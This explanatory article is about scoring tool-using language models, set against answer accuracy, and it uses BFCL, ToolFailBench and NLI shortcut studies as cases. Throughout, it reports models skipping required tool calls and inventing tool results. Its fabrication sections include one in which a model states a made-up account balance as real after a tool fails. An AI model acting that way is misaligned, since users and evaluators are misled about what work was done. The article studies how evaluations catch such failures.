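# Tool-chain F1 versus answer accuracy in tests of tool-using language models

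## What a tool-calling test measures

A language model by itself only produces text. To look up today's price, move a file or run an engineering simulation, it has to use other software, usually through function calling, also called tool use. Developers give the model descriptions of functions, and the model can respond to a user with a structured request to run one of them. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues describe this ability as essential for agents, systems in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps.

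Researchers measure tool calling with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some rules score only the model's final answers. Answer accuracy, for example, is the share of questions on which the final answer matches a reference answer. Other rules, such as tool-chain F1, score the calls the model made along the way. Tool-chain F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's calls that the test's designers expected with the share of the expected calls that the model made. The same model can do well on one score and badly on the other.

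### How function calling works

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a page from a public collection of model tests, shows a complete test item. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model receives this question and a description of one function, `calc_binomial_probability`. The description explains what the function computes and lists three required arguments: the number of trials (n), the number of successes (k) and the probability of success on a single trial (p). The expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

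The model only writes that line. A separate program, the harness, reads the call, runs the function and puts the result, about 0.0013, into the conversation. The model then either makes another call, using the result of the last one, or answers the user, which ends the run. The die question takes one call, while a task such as rebooking a journey may take many. The full record of a run, with the calls, their results and the final answer, is called its trace, or in some papers its trajectory.

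Consider an invented example, a test for models that assist electricity engineers. The model has access to a network simulator, and the test puts this question to it: "If line 12 is disconnected, does any voltage fall below the limit?" The test's authors expect four calls:

1. `load_network` opens the stored model of the grid.
2. `disconnect_line` takes line 12 out of service.
3. `run_power_flow` works out how power redistributes itself over the remaining lines, and what voltage results at each point of the network.
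4. `read_lowest_voltage` returns the smallest of those voltages.

If the limit is 0.95 of the network's nominal voltage and the simulation gives a lowest value of 0.97, the reference answer is "no".

A question's reference chain is the sequence of calls that the authors expect. A required step is, more narrowly, a call without which nobody could establish the answer from the information given. `run_power_flow` is clearly a required step, because something has to compute the voltages that follow the loss of line 12, which appear in neither the question nor the stored network. `read_lowest_voltage` is less clear, because if the simulator also had a function that lists every voltage, a model could call that instead and pick out the smallest value itself. `read_lowest_voltage` would then no longer be a required step, though it would still belong to the reference chain.

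A model could make no calls and still reply "no", perhaps because power companies usually plan their networks to survive the loss of one line. The reference answer is also "no", so a test that scores only the answer marks the run as right. Another model that makes all four calls, reads 0.97 and then replies "no" gets the same mark.

### What a test can score

A test can score four things in a model's response to the line 12 question. The smallest is the form of each call. A program can check that `disconnect_line` exists, that the model supplied a line number, and that the number is 12. This check is precise and easy to run, but a model can pass it by writing one correctly formed call and then stopping, or by writing four in an order that makes no sense.

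A test can also measure the whole chain of calls, which the program compares with the reference chain. Tool-chain F1 is one such measure, and stricter ones require the same calls in the same order. A chain score would distinguish the two models above, since one made every expected call and the other made none.

A test can also check the end state, which is the state of the environment after the run. This suits tasks such as booking a flight or moving a file, where the end state is the goal and the calls that led to it may not matter much. It suits the line 12 question less well. The simulator would show whether line 12 is out of service and whether a power-flow solution exists, but reading a voltage changes nothing in the simulator, so an end-state check alone could not show whether the model read the result.

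Tests can also score the final answer, usually by exact match with a reference. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes early benchmarks that checked whether a model could produce valid calls, and later ones that measured success on the whole task. This change made tests more realistic, but it also made the score a less direct measure of the calls.

### What the Berkeley leaderboard scores

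The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a public ranking run by researchers at UC Berkeley. The survey calls it a widely used reference point. Its current version, V4, dates from 17 July 2025, according to G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's notes. V4 combines several tests that score different things. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation for a program that runs the benchmark, gives the weights of the five groups in the overall score.

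| Group | Weight | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | Searching the web; storing and retrieving information in a memory |
| Multi-turn | 30% | Conversations in which the model operates simulated services |
| Live | 10% | Single requests contributed by users |
| Non-live | 10% | Single requests written by the benchmark's authors |
| Hallucination | 10% | Requests for which none of the functions on offer is suitable, so that the right response is to call nothing |

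For single requests, the test measures the form of the call. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains that a program turns the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured breakdown into function name and arguments, and compares it with a reference. The function does not have to run. Patil and colleagues chose this method because it scales easily to thousands of functions.

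*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes the multi-turn group, which has 800 items in four categories of 200, each item with one reference chain. The services include a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking system. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examine the checker's code in its March 2026 release. After each user turn, the checker runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. Both copies must end in the same visible state, and every value that the reference calls returned in that turn must appear among the values the model's calls have returned so far. A turn also fails if the reference chain has calls for it and the model makes none, and a single failed turn fails the whole item.

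These rules fall between a chain score and an end-state check. They don't penalize extra calls that leave the state correct. The code contains a check on the order of calls, but the developers have disabled it.

The model that replied "no" to the line 12 question without a call would fail this checker, because the reference chain has calls and the model made none. A model that loaded the network, disconnected the line and then guessed would also fail, since its results would not include the value 0.97. So the multi-turn part of BFCL catches the skipped simulation, but neither condition covers what the model tells the user. A model could make all four calls, misread 0.97 as a breach of the limit, tell the engineer "yes", and pass.

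In the agentic group's web-search tasks, the model issues queries, reads search snippets or whole pages, and writes an answer based on them (*AgenticQwen*, 2026). The memory tasks use three kinds of store.

One model can score high in one group and low in another on the same leaderboard because the groups score different objects. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports BFCL V4 results for Goedel-Prover-V2, a model for writing formal mathematical proofs, before and after further training on examples of tool use in that field. One of the retrained versions got 93.5% on simple Python calls and 25% on the basic multi-turn conversations. Both numbers measure "function calling", but a reader who saw only the 93.5% would expect a far more useful assistant than the multi-turn result suggests.

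### Construct validity

Psychologists face the same problem with constructs such as intelligence and personality, which cannot be measured directly as height can. A test of a construct gives only indirect evidence of it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the concept's original formulation to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. The two core criteria for construct validity are that scores on tests of the same ability should agree with one another and that they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of something else.

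The proof-writing model shows how easily a score can go astray on this count. Before its retraining, it scored 91.25% on BFCL's non-live requests with no suitable function, where the right response is to make no call. That looks like good judgment about when to leave the tools alone. But on a live category that tests the reverse, whether a model makes a call when a suitable function is available, the same model scored 6.25%, and it scored close to zero on multi-turn conversations. A likelier explanation is that it often produced no valid call even when the request needed one. It did get 46.5% of the simple Python requests right, but only 25% of the requests on which it had to choose among several functions. In the retrained version with the 93.5%, the 91.25% fell to 33.75% and the 6.25% rose to 100%, so the model now called functions whether or not they suited the request. Neither version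 gave much sign of the ability that the 91.25% seemed to demonstrate. (According to EvalScope, the live category with the 6.25% does not count toward BFCL's overall score.)

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) offer the broadest survey of how common such problems are. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Using a keyword search, an automated screening and a manual check, they narrowed these to 445 articles that each introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each article defined the ability being tested, what tasks it chose, how it scored them and what it claimed based on the results.

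Almost every article had a weakness in at least one of these areas. Only 53.4% presented any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Exact matching was by far the most common scoring method, used for at least some tasks in 81.3% of the benchmarks and as the only method in 40.7%. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The individual percentages are somewhat rough. Most articles had a single main reviewer, and on the 46 that two people reviewed, agreement was moderate (an average of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at one of these conferences. Still, only a very large error would overturn the main finding.

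Bean and colleagues also write that, for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer is as important as whether the answer is correct. They have memorization in mind, since a model that has seen a test question in its training data can repeat the solution without any reasoning. Similarly, a model that skips a simulation can be scored as correct without using the ability that the question was written to test.

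### False passes and false fails

A benchmark can score a failed run as a success (a false pass) or a successful run as a failure (a false fail). *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) calls these false positives and false negatives, and identifies them by comparing the official verdict with the judgment of experts who have read the whole trace.

Both terms depend on what counts as success, so a test needs a stated claim about what it measures before anyone can count its errors. The experts in that study judged whether the run had achieved the user's objective. By that standard, the bare "no" about line 12 is a borderline case, because the engineer got the right answer but had no grounds for relying on it. If the claim is that the test measures whether a model can carry out a simulation study, the run is clearly a false pass, because the model did not carry one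 out.

False fails are just as easy to produce. Suppose a model makes all four calls, reads 0.97 and replies, "The lowest voltage is 0.97, so the network stays within the limit." An exact match against "no" marks this reply wrong, although it is correct and more useful than the one-word answer.

A right answer is sometimes all a user needs, but it does not by itself show that the model can carry out the procedure, which means opening the correct network, disconnecting the correct line, running the simulation and reading its result. Showing that requires the trace of the model's tool calls.

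Asking more questions of the same kind does not necessarily close the gap. If the invented test had 100 questions about 100 different lines, and the reference answer were "no" for 90 of them, a model that always replied "no" would reach 90% answer accuracy without ever opening the simulator. The ten questions it got wrong would be all the cases in which losing a line would push a voltage below the limit.

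## How a right answer can come without the required tool calls

Few models would answer "no" to all 100 questions about disconnected lines. More often, a model runs the simulator on some questions and answers the rest without it. Many of the answers given without it can still be right, either by luck or for reasons that make them as trustworthy as a simulated answer.

### Guesses and memories

The simplest way is to guess among a few possible answers. A coin toss gets the line 12 question right half the time. A blind guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time, but models seldom guess blindly. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, tested models on 158 four-option questions about PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. Sometimes a model set up the simulation wrongly and got a value that matched none of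 the options. GPT-5.1 then tended to pick the nearest option, at least when it could see the simulator's report, and about a third of those picks were right.

An experienced human user of PHREEQC took 75 of the same questions and could also choose "E" if no option matched or the answer was unknown. This person chose E 13 times, got 60 questions right and got 2 wrong. The models didn't have option E, so they guessed after some failed simulations, and some of those guesses were correct.

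A model can also recall the answer from its training data. One example is the question "What is the MD5 hash of 'hello'?" An MD5 hash is a 32-character string that a program computes from a text, and hardly anyone would work it out by hand. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless includes the question among the easy items of its When2Tool benchmark, because a model may have memorized the hash of such a common word. A correct reply therefore doesn't show whether the model can use a hashing tool.

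### Answers that need less than the full chain

Some questions give all the information needed to answer them, so the model can calculate the answer in its reply. Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi (2026) wrote 150 multiple-choice questions about a simulated local power network for *VeraGrid-Agent*. One kind asks for the magnitude of a line's impedance, √(r² + x²), and gives the line's resistance r and reactance x in the prompt. If r = 0.05 and x = 0.11, the model can calculate the magnitude, about 0.121, without running a simulation.

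The designers rated one-step calculations like this as medium difficulty. Without the simulator, all seven models did better on the medium questions (27 to 34 right out of 50) than on the easy ones (18 to 24), some of which require looking up voltages that only a simulation can supply. A question's apparent difficulty is evidently a poor guide to whether it needs the tool.

Sometimes the prompt contains the answer. The same prompt gives the network's voltage as 12.47 kV, and one of the easy question types asks for the base voltage, so a model only has to copy it. Another tool's output can also contain the needed value. Suppose that `load_network`, in the line 12 task, returned a short summary with the network that included the lowest voltage after the loss of any single line, 0.96. A model could then reply "no" after one call, with good evidence but without running a simulation.

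A different problem arises when the change that the model was supposed to simulate doesn't affect the answer. Suppose the lowest voltage is 0.98 with line 12 in service and 0.97 with it out. A model loads the network, runs the power flow without disconnecting the line, gets 0.98 and replies "no". This matches the reference answer, although the model simulated the wrong situation. Disconnecting line 21 by mistake would probably have produced the same answer, because most single changes to a well-built network leave every voltage within the limit.

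This is less likely when the answer is a number, but coincidences do occur. Zhang and colleagues checked their automatic labels by reading 58 runs with numerical answers. In five of them, the correct option happened to match a number that PHREEQC had printed for a different reaction step or solution.

### Invented tool results

A model may also write as though it had used a tool when it had not. For example, it may answer the line 12 question with "The power flow gives a lowest voltage of 0.98, so no." That answer is right even if the trace contains no tool call.

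*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows one way a right answer can come without the required tool calls. The study re-scored 33,583 runs by 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The models wrote their calls as ordinary text, and the test harness looked first for a line beginning "Final Answer:". If a model wrote a call and a final answer in the same output, the run ended before the harness executed the call, and the answer gave a result the model had predicted. In one part of the study, 462 of the commercial models' 469 runs without a tool call followed this pattern. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5% of runs reported a result that no tool had returned.

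The harness accounts for some of the missing tool calls. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of its runs with this harness and in 93.5% when it could use native function calling.

Weak answer-matching then marked invented answers as correct. The stored references described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and a simple text rule accepted answers that shared a key word with the description. By that rule, Gemini-2.0-Flash was right in 63.4% of 306 runs, although it had executed no tool in 94% of them. Gurram also wrote a validator that checks the calls, their arguments, the resulting state and the values reported, and it passed only 5.6% of the same runs. Exact numerical references would have caught most of the invented answers, since an invented temperature seldom equals the real one, but yes/no references would have caught far fewer.

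A model can also invent an answer after making the call. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and then gave it an unusable response. One item asks for an account balance and returns a garbled string. A fabricating model might state a balance of $4,182.30 instead of saying that the value is unreadable. The study counted a response as dishonest if it presented a bad value as real or gave a false excuse. When the tool's response carried the status "error", the model was never dishonest under the main prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was redacted, 45.3% of its responses were dishonest. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) likewise finds that the problem starts when an agent accepts faulty data on first contact, before any retry. An invented balance will almost always be wrong, but it could easily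 lead to the right answer if the question were whether the account can cover a $50 payment.

### How skipping affects accuracy

Let c be the share of questions on which a model runs the required step, a_run its accuracy on those questions, and a_skip its accuracy on the others. Then

accuracy = c × a_run + (1 − c) × a_skip

Consider a test of 100 yes/no questions, 80 of which have the answer "no". A model runs the simulator on 40 questions and gets 38 right, so a_run is 0.95. It says "no" to the other 60. If those 60 have the same 80% share of "no" as the whole test, it gets 48 of them right, and a_skip is 0.80:

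accuracy = 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.38 + 0.48 = 0.86

A model that runs the simulation every time and gets 85 answers right scores one point lower than the skipping model, which gets 86 right. But only 38 of those 86 answers can be based on a simulation. The skipping model also misses all 12 "yes" cases among the questions where it skipped the simulation, so it finds at most 8 of the 20 disconnections that would cause a voltage problem. The model that always simulates finds 17 if its 15 mistakes are spread evenly across "yes" and "no" cases.

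The 86% depends on how many "yes" cases were among the skipped questions. If all 20 were, the skipping model would get only 40 of the 60 skipped questions right and score 78% overall. If none were, it would score 98%. A model that is good at recognizing safe cases could therefore skip most of the required tool calls and still have very high accuracy.

Accuracy also changes little with c when a_run and a_skip are close together. The gap in the example is 0.15, so simulating ten more questions would add an expected 1.5 points, which is less than the standard error of about 3.5 points for an 86% score on 100 questions. On the questions by Tripathi and colleagues, however, every model scored over 50 points higher with the simulator than without it. Each ten-point drop in c would therefore lower accuracy by around five points, making regular skipping easy to notice.

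### How often models skip

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) directly measured skipped tool calls, using 1,000 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. A tool is necessary for 750 of them. The other 250 are controls that a model should answer without a call, such as explaining how dollar-cost averaging works.

The 750 tasks are designed to catch models that answer from memory. Each tool is a mock-up that deliberately returns a different value from the one a model is likely to remember. A stock-price tool might return $247.83 where the training data would suggest about $180. The finance prompt also instructs the model to call a tool for any specific value and not to rely on memory. In each run, the model first decides whether to call a tool, then writes its answer without being able to make further calls. A rule-based program and two language models each label the run,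 and the majority label is used.

Every run on the 750 tasks gets one of four labels. In clean use, the model calls the expected tool and its answer follows the result. In a tool-skip, the trace contains no valid executed call. In a result-ignore, the model makes the call but does not use the result in its answer. In an output fabrication, the model makes the call and adds invented details. The table gives the percentages for six of the 19 models in the main comparison and the range over all 19.

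| Model | Clean use | Tool-skip | Result-ignore | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33 | 19.87 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.14 | 14.17 | 5.48 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.84 | 17.45 | 4.30 | 2.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.28 | 28.53 | 5.11 | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 |
| All 19 models | 47.32–86.33 | 11.80–28.53 | 0.67–30.43 | 0.13–2.42 |

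Skipping the required tool call was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which more often made the call and then ignored the result. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini had almost the same rate of clean use, but GPT-5.4-Mini skipped calls less often and ignored results about eight times as often as Qwen3.6-27B.

On the control questions, which needed no tool, 17 of the 19 models called one at most 1.61% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B did so on 77.73% of them and Llama-3.1-8B on 98.39%. The 8B model still had a tool-skip rate of about 20% where a tool was necessary, so frequent calling does not show that a model can judge when it needs a tool.

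The skip rates are probably somewhat higher than the true rates at which models answer without a tool, because the label also covers refusals and calls that a model wrote as plain text, which the harness never ran. The instructions for both judging models also include calls to the wrong tool under this label. The 19 models do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

These rates do not show how often a model answers correctly after skipping a required tool call. The traps in ToolFailBench make remembered values wrong, so a_skip is close to zero and a model that skips loses marks. It could still earn marks on a test that uses real values or yes/no answers.

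Soni left two further models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, out of the main comparison because they produced no clean executed calls on the 750 tasks. Several of their answers nevertheless opened with "Per", the name of a tool and a plausible value. The sample answer in the finance prompt has exactly this form, so the models may have copied the template without doing the work behind it. (For mistral-7b, a fault in the program that reads the calls may be partly responsible.)

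### Whether models can tell that a tool is needed

Skipping tool calls would do little damage if models skipped only those they could manage without. When2Tool tests this in 18 simulated environments, each with easy, medium and hard tasks. The environments cover calculation, factual knowledge and tracing step-by-step procedures such as short computer programs. Sun and colleagues found that, without tools, six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families averaged 69.4% accuracy on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones. The hard factual questions are about invented facts that exist only in the tool's database, such as the year of the "Accord of Velmorath".

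Without instructions to limit tool use, these models called tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the prompt described tools as expensive and asked the models to use them sparingly, they made fewer calls on both easy and hard tasks. Average accuracy dropped by 6.3 points on the easy tasks and 11.1 points on the hard ones, where the tools mattered most.

Asking a model to reason first about whether it needed a tool sometimes lowered its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model described the calls it was going to make but almost never made a valid one.

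The models' internal states contained better information about when they needed a tool than their behavior suggested. Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's activations just before it began its reply, to predict whether the model would fail the task without a tool. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a random task the model fails without a tool gets a higher score than a random task it solves without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the classifiers reached 0.89 to 0.96. Within a single difficulty level they still reached 0.83 to 0.96, so they did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones.

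The researchers also put this information to use. When the classifier judged a tool unnecessary, they started the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, they started it with a sentence saying that the model needed a tool. This reduced the number of calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

The labels behind these figures are imperfect because a task counts as needing no tool if the model got it right without one. Some tasks, such as "Is 17 a prime number?", have only two possible answers, so some lucky guesses must have been counted as tasks the model could do.

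### Simulator output that goes unread

A model can run the simulator without reading the part of the output that matters. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, PHREEQC's report either appeared in the conversation, cut only if it was very long, or went into a file with a table of contents from which the model could open sections. In the file version, GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 41.8% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53.0%, GPT-5.2 in 60.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10.5%.

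A PHREEQC user can ask the program to write chosen quantities to a second file, and the GPT models usually read this file instead of the official report. It contained the same values with more digits, so an answer based on it is still supported.

Leaving the report unopened did lead to some wrong answers. On one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated the second value and chose 2.750, which was wrong. Overall, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points lower when the report was in a file than when it was in the conversation. For GPT-5.4 the difference was too small to detect, so its accuracy did not reveal that it had left about four in ten reports unopened.

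PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could re-run all 11,007 simulations that the models had set up. For each run with a numerical answer, they checked whether any simulation had produced the correct value, whether that value had reached the model, and whether the model had then answered with it. Multiplying these three rates gives the share of runs in which the model saw the correct value and answered with it. For GPT-5.2 with the file version, this is 62.5% × 90.7% × 82.4%, or about 47%. Total accuracy is this share plus the share of runs with what Zhang and colleagues call unsupported answers, which are right even though the model never saw the correct value.

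When the GPT and Claude models gave a right numerical answer, the correct value had been visible to them in 69% to 95% of cases. The other 5% to 31% of right answers were therefore unsupported, and in most of these the model had picked the nearest option. These figures come from one program and one question format, and having to choose among four options encourages guessing. But these models had a working simulator and were told not to guess, so unsupported right answers could well be more common in a test that gives models less reason to use the tool.

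### Harmless and unsupported skipping

If a model multiplies 235 by 48 in its reply and gets 11,280, calling a calculator would only have added delay. The reference chain may include a calculator call, but the call wasn't required, since the question contains both numbers. Skipping it is harmless as long as the model can do such calculations reliably, which means getting them right on repeated attempts and with other numbers of the same size. The reply doesn't show that the model can use a calculator, but that matters only if the test is meant to measure that ability.

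A model's own skill cannot replace a tool call when the missing information is in neither the question nor the model. Examples are the current balance of an account and the voltages after the loss of line 12, which must be worked out from stored network data that the model has not opened. A right answer given without the call may be a lucky guess or a reasonable assumption about what usually happens, but either way it is unsupported. A right answer is also unsupported if the model ran the power flow with line 12 still connected, even though its trace includes a simulation.

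Long calculations fall in between. A model could in principle trace a 20-step program or work out the determinant of a five-by-five matrix in text, but it is likely to make a mistake. For such steps, it makes sense to call skipping the tool harmless only if the model is about as accurate without it as with it on the same kind of question.

When most questions have the same answer, however, equal accuracy is not enough, since a model that always says "no" may do as well as one that simulates. Changing the facts and checking whether the answer changes too can help tell them apart. If the network were weaker, and losing line 12 brought the lowest voltage down to 0.94, a model that had worked out the voltages would now say "yes", while one that relied on most lines being safe to lose would still say "no".

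## Inflated scores in other language-model tests and how they were exposed

Tests that involve no tools have the same weakness. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly found that a model could do well on a test of reading or reasoning while ignoring part of the text, or while reasoning badly. They exposed this with three kinds of control:

- removing a part of the question that should be necessary
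- changing the question so that the right answer changes
- inspecting the steps that the model wrote before its answer

### Removing part of the question

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, paid workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

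Natural language inference tests ask for a label describing how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so a model should need both to answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% of the main MultiNLI test set, while always choosing the most common label would have given 34.3% and 35.4%. The score of a model that sees only part of each question is called a partial-input baseline.

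The classifier had learned the workers' writing habits. To contradict a premise, they often added a word like "not" or "nobody". To write a sentence that followed from it, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For neutral hypotheses, they often made up a reason or purpose, such as selling the sticks to support a family.

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into easy items, which the classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. DIIN, one of the best models of the time, scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some hard items may be difficult for other reasons, so shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. But the 86.5% score probably overstated the model's inference ability.

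Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same control on ten datasets. On six of them, a model that saw only hypotheses did better than always guessing the most common label. On SPR it reached 86.6%, while the best published result from a model with both sentences was 80.6%. On the other four datasets it did no better than that guess, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because a stronger model might find cues that this one missed.

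*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also reach high accuracy when language models write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked well on another's, so the models' writing probably shares some patterns.

Reading tests with several paragraphs have a similar problem. HotpotQA, from 2018, contains questions that should take two steps to answer. For example, to answer the invented question "Which university did the founder of Acme Airlines attend?", a model should find the founder's name in one paragraph and her university in another. But if only one paragraph mentions a university, the model can answer without knowing who founded the airline.

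Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine information from two. It scored 67 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers, about as well as the best models designed to reason in several steps. People who did not see all the necessary paragraphs could still answer over 80% of the questions. With this problem in mind, Trivedi and colleagues built *MuSiQue* (2022) by chaining simple questions together so that each step depended on the previous answer, and the score of a one-step model fell by 30 points.

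Models can sometimes find the right answer in a multiple-choice test from the options alone. The Story Cloze test asks a model to choose the better of two endings for a short story. According to Poliak and colleagues, a 2017 system achieved the best result of its time using only the writing style of the two endings, without the story. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction?*, gave four large language models the options from three multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorization alone did not seem to explain this. The models could sometimes infer the question from the options, which takes some skill, but not the skill the tests should measure.

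### Changing the question so that the answer changes

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that inference models used a different shortcut, which needs both sentences. A model might answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. That answer is right for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but wrong if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

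MultiNLI gives a model little reason to learn the difference. Its training set has 2,158 pairs that fit the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues therefore created HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that covers three versions of the shortcut:

- **Word overlap:** the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, in any order.
- **Unbroken stretch:** the hypothesis is a continuous piece of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced.
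- **Complete clause:** the hypothesis is a whole clause of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not mean that the artist slept.

For each version, "entailment" is the right answer for half of the pairs, so a model that always uses the shortcut gets that half right and the other half wrong. The four models tested, which had all done well on MultiNLI, came close to this pattern on HANS. They were almost always right when the answer was "entailment", but mostly scored below 10% on the other half. Even BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object.

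Later work found that larger models do much better, with some exceptions. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several chat models on samples from HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) tested BERT again, comparing ordinary training with methods designed to remove shortcuts. The table shows percentage accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Model | Word overlap | Unbroken stretch | Complete clause |
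|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| BERT, best shortcut-removal method that still recognized entailment | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |

The BERT figures for word overlap varied widely between training runs, so they are only a rough guide. The chat models are also old now.

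A result from Yuan and colleagues shows how accuracy can mislead. When they put three solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI questions rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. On the complete-clause pairs from HANS where the shortcut fails, its accuracy dropped from 40.2% to 9.3%. With the examples, the model answered "entailment" much more often, which lowered its accuracy only on HANS.

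### Whether a model uses the shortcut

The hypothesis-only classifiers are limited evidence about the models that people want to evaluate, because they are different models and never had a premise to read. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training them to teaching a person from exercises with the relevant context removed. That person can only learn tricks, whereas someone who gets the full exercises may learn the task properly.

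To test this, they used a RoBERTa model (a successor to BERT) trained on complete SNLI examples. They selected test items that simpler models, such as one given only the hypothesis, had labeled correctly. They then edited each premise by hand to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox in a green field, and the edited one has her riding it in the Sahara, which changes the label from "contradiction" to "entailment".

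A model that ignored the premise would get every edited item wrong. RoBERTa got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible label changes, and 42% when the label changed from "neutral" to "entailment". On 300 further items from a related task, it got about 75% right. So RoBERTa usually used the premise, even though its training data contained many cues that made this unnecessary.

That doesn't hold for every dataset. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea by replacing each premise with one from another item chosen at random. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the right answer becomes "neutral" (or "no entailment" if there are only two labels). The researchers counted how often a model gave up its original answer of "entailment" or "contradiction". On a small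 inference dataset called RTE, the trained models did so 97% to 100% of the time. On MultiNLI they did so only 46.9% to 81.8% of the time, so they often kept their answer after the original premise was gone.

No one could have predicted this from the partial-input baseline alone. The reading test SQuAD 2.0 also had a very high partial-input baseline, yet models trained on it changed their answers at least 97.6% of the time when part of the input changed. A second 2024 paper by Balepur and Rudinger, *Is Your LLM Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, reached a similar conclusion about answer options. It tested 12 models on questions where relying on the options alone would lead to mistakes, and found no sign that the models relied on them alone when they could also see the question.

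A model that passes one such check may still rely on other shortcuts. A model that relies on word overlap would fail HANS but, as Elazar and colleagues point out, would do well on their check, because two unrelated sentences share few words.

The most recent study of these inference tests combines removal and change. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from the test items and measured how much of its performance each model kept:

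share kept = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

With three labels, chance accuracy is 33.3%. A model that drops from 90% to 65% therefore keeps 31.7 of its 56.7 points above chance, or about 56%. Seven large language models that answered directly, along with RoBERTa, kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool strong models. An eighth language model, Grok 4.7, reasoned before answering and kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%), though on a smaller sample.

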